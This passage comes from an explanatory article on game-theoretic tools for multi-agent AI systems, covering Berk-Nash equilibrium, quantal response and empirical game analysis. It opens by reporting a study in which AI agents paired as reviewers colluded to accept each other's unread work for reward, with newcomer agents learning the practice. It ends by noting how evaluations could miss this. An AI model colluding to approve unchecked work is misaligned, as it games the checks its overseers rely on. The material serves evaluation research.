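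This belief didn't depend on the partner. When a new agent replaced one member of a pair and the reward stopped, the remaining agent still accepted unread work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model, while the newcomer never did. If the reward continued, the newcomer soon learned to accept unread work too. Collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs even when the newcomer was a different model. Q-learning sellers, by contrast, lost most of their extra profit when they met a new rival.

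The results come from one kind of task and only from pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes. Cahyono notes that pairs that took longer to start might stop more easily.

### Equilibrium with wrong beliefs or noisy choices

Game theorists have concepts for players who misunderstand their game or choose imperfectly. In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, each player best-responds to its beliefs, which can be wrong only about things it never observes. For example, a pricing agent that wrongly expects a price war if it undercuts will never undercut, so it never discovers its mistake. More experimentation could correct it.

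Experimentation may not help if the truth is outside everything the player considers possible. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, separate the objective game from each player's subjective model, which is the set of explanations that the player is willing to consider. In a *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, each player best-responds to the explanation in its model that best fits what it observes. Let $\sigma(x)$ be how often the player takes action $x$, $Q(y \mid x)$ the true probability of the consequence $y$, and $Q_\theta(y \mid x)$ its probability under explanation $\theta$. The best fit is the $\theta$ that minimises

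$$\sum_x \sigma(x) \sum_y Q(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{Q(y \mid x)}{Q_\theta(y \mid x)}.$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Because $\sigma(x)$ weights each term, a player's own behaviour affects which explanation fits best.

One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples is a taxpayer who doesn't realise that the tax rate rises with income. An AI agent could make the same mistake with a database that provides 100 free queries a day and charges 1 for each further query. If the agent assumes that every query costs the same and sends 200, it pays 100 and concludes that the price is 0.50. It will keep sending 200 if the last one is worth 0.50 to it, even though that query costs 1. If it also tries 190 and 210 queries, it gets bills of 90 and 110, and the best-fitting single price is still about 0.50.

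Esponda and Pouzo prove that if players who learn in this way settle into stable behaviour, that behaviour is a Berk-Nash equilibrium. If every player's model includes the true explanation and the evidence singles out one explanation, the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. The theorem assumes that players treat their environment as stable, which is doubtful when the other agents are learning too.

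*Quantal response equilibrium* models noisy choices instead of wrong beliefs. Players choose better actions more often than worse ones but sometimes make mistakes, and each responds to the noise in the others' behaviour. In the usual version, a player chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda u(a)}$, where $u(a)$ is the action's expected payoff and a larger $\lambda$ means fewer mistakes. In the server game with $\lambda = 1$, each agent dares with probability 0.43 instead of the Nash probability of 1/3, so the server crashes 18% of the time instead of 11%. Noise could also explain why the models that Huynh and colleagues tested contributed more to a shared pool as contributing became less costly, even though keeping the money always earned them more.

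A researcher who can choose the noise or the faulty model after seeing the data can fit a wide range of behaviour. These concepts therefore make testable predictions only if the researcher specifies the agents' errors in advance. They also require a complete list of the players and their actions, so they would not have predicted the message board.

### Estimating the payoffs by running the agents

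Developers can measure some of this by letting the trained agents play and recording what happens. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) reviews this approach. Researchers choose a few policies, run them against each other in a simulator, and enter the average results in a payoff table, called the *empirical game*. They then look for its equilibria in the usual way.

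Each row of the table is a whole trained policy, so the player is whoever decides which policy to deploy. The agents don't have to maximise anything or hold correct beliefs, because the table records the results of what they do.

Suppose two companies share a job queue. Each can deploy a patient agent, which waits between requests, or an eager one, which asks more often. A third policy, flooding, exists but nobody has tested it yet. These are the jobs that a company's agent completes per hour:

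| | Other agent is patient | Other agent is eager | Other agent floods (untested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Eager | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Flooding (untested) | 12 | 8 | 2 |

With only the first two policies, the patient agent is better whatever the other company does. Both companies therefore deploy it and complete 10 jobs an hour each, and the analysis suggests that the queue is stable. But if the companies can also flood the queue, one that switches to flooding completes 12. Flooding is better than both other policies whatever the other company does, so the only equilibrium is for both companies to flood the queue and complete 2 jobs an hour.

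The payoffs in the first analysis were correct. Both companies using patient agents is an exact equilibrium of the two-policy game, but in the three-policy game a company can gain 2 by deviating, because of one new payoff, the 12 in the bottom row. Wellman and colleagues point out that checking whether a combination is an equilibrium requires only its own payoffs and those for single deviations from it. Checking a candidate therefore takes much less work than filling in the whole table.

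To find policies like flooding, researchers can train a new agent against the current equilibrium, add it to the table if it does better, solve the larger game and repeat. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) describes a popular family of such methods, called *policy space response oracles*. If the new agent does no better, the equilibrium has passed a test, but a better policy may still exist, as with the Go programs.

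The payoffs are also estimates. Suppose the number of completed jobs varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4. With 16 runs per cell, the difference between the patient agent's 10 and the eager agent's 9 has a standard error of 1.4, so the order could easily be wrong. With 400 runs, the standard error is 0.28. The number of cells also grows quickly. Ten agents in interchangeable roles, each with one of five policies, can form 1,001 combinations. Wellman and colleagues describe ways to estimate the payoffs for some combinations from those for others, or to replace a large group of agents with a smaller one.

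The simulator must also resemble the place where the agents will work. If it has no writable shared storage, the agents can't exchange messages through such storage during the test. The test runs must also start from histories like those that deployed agents will have. A developer who tested Cahyono's three models with empty memories and no reward would see no collusion, but under the same payoffs, pairs with a history of collusion accepted each other's work without reading it in 56% to 100% of episodes.
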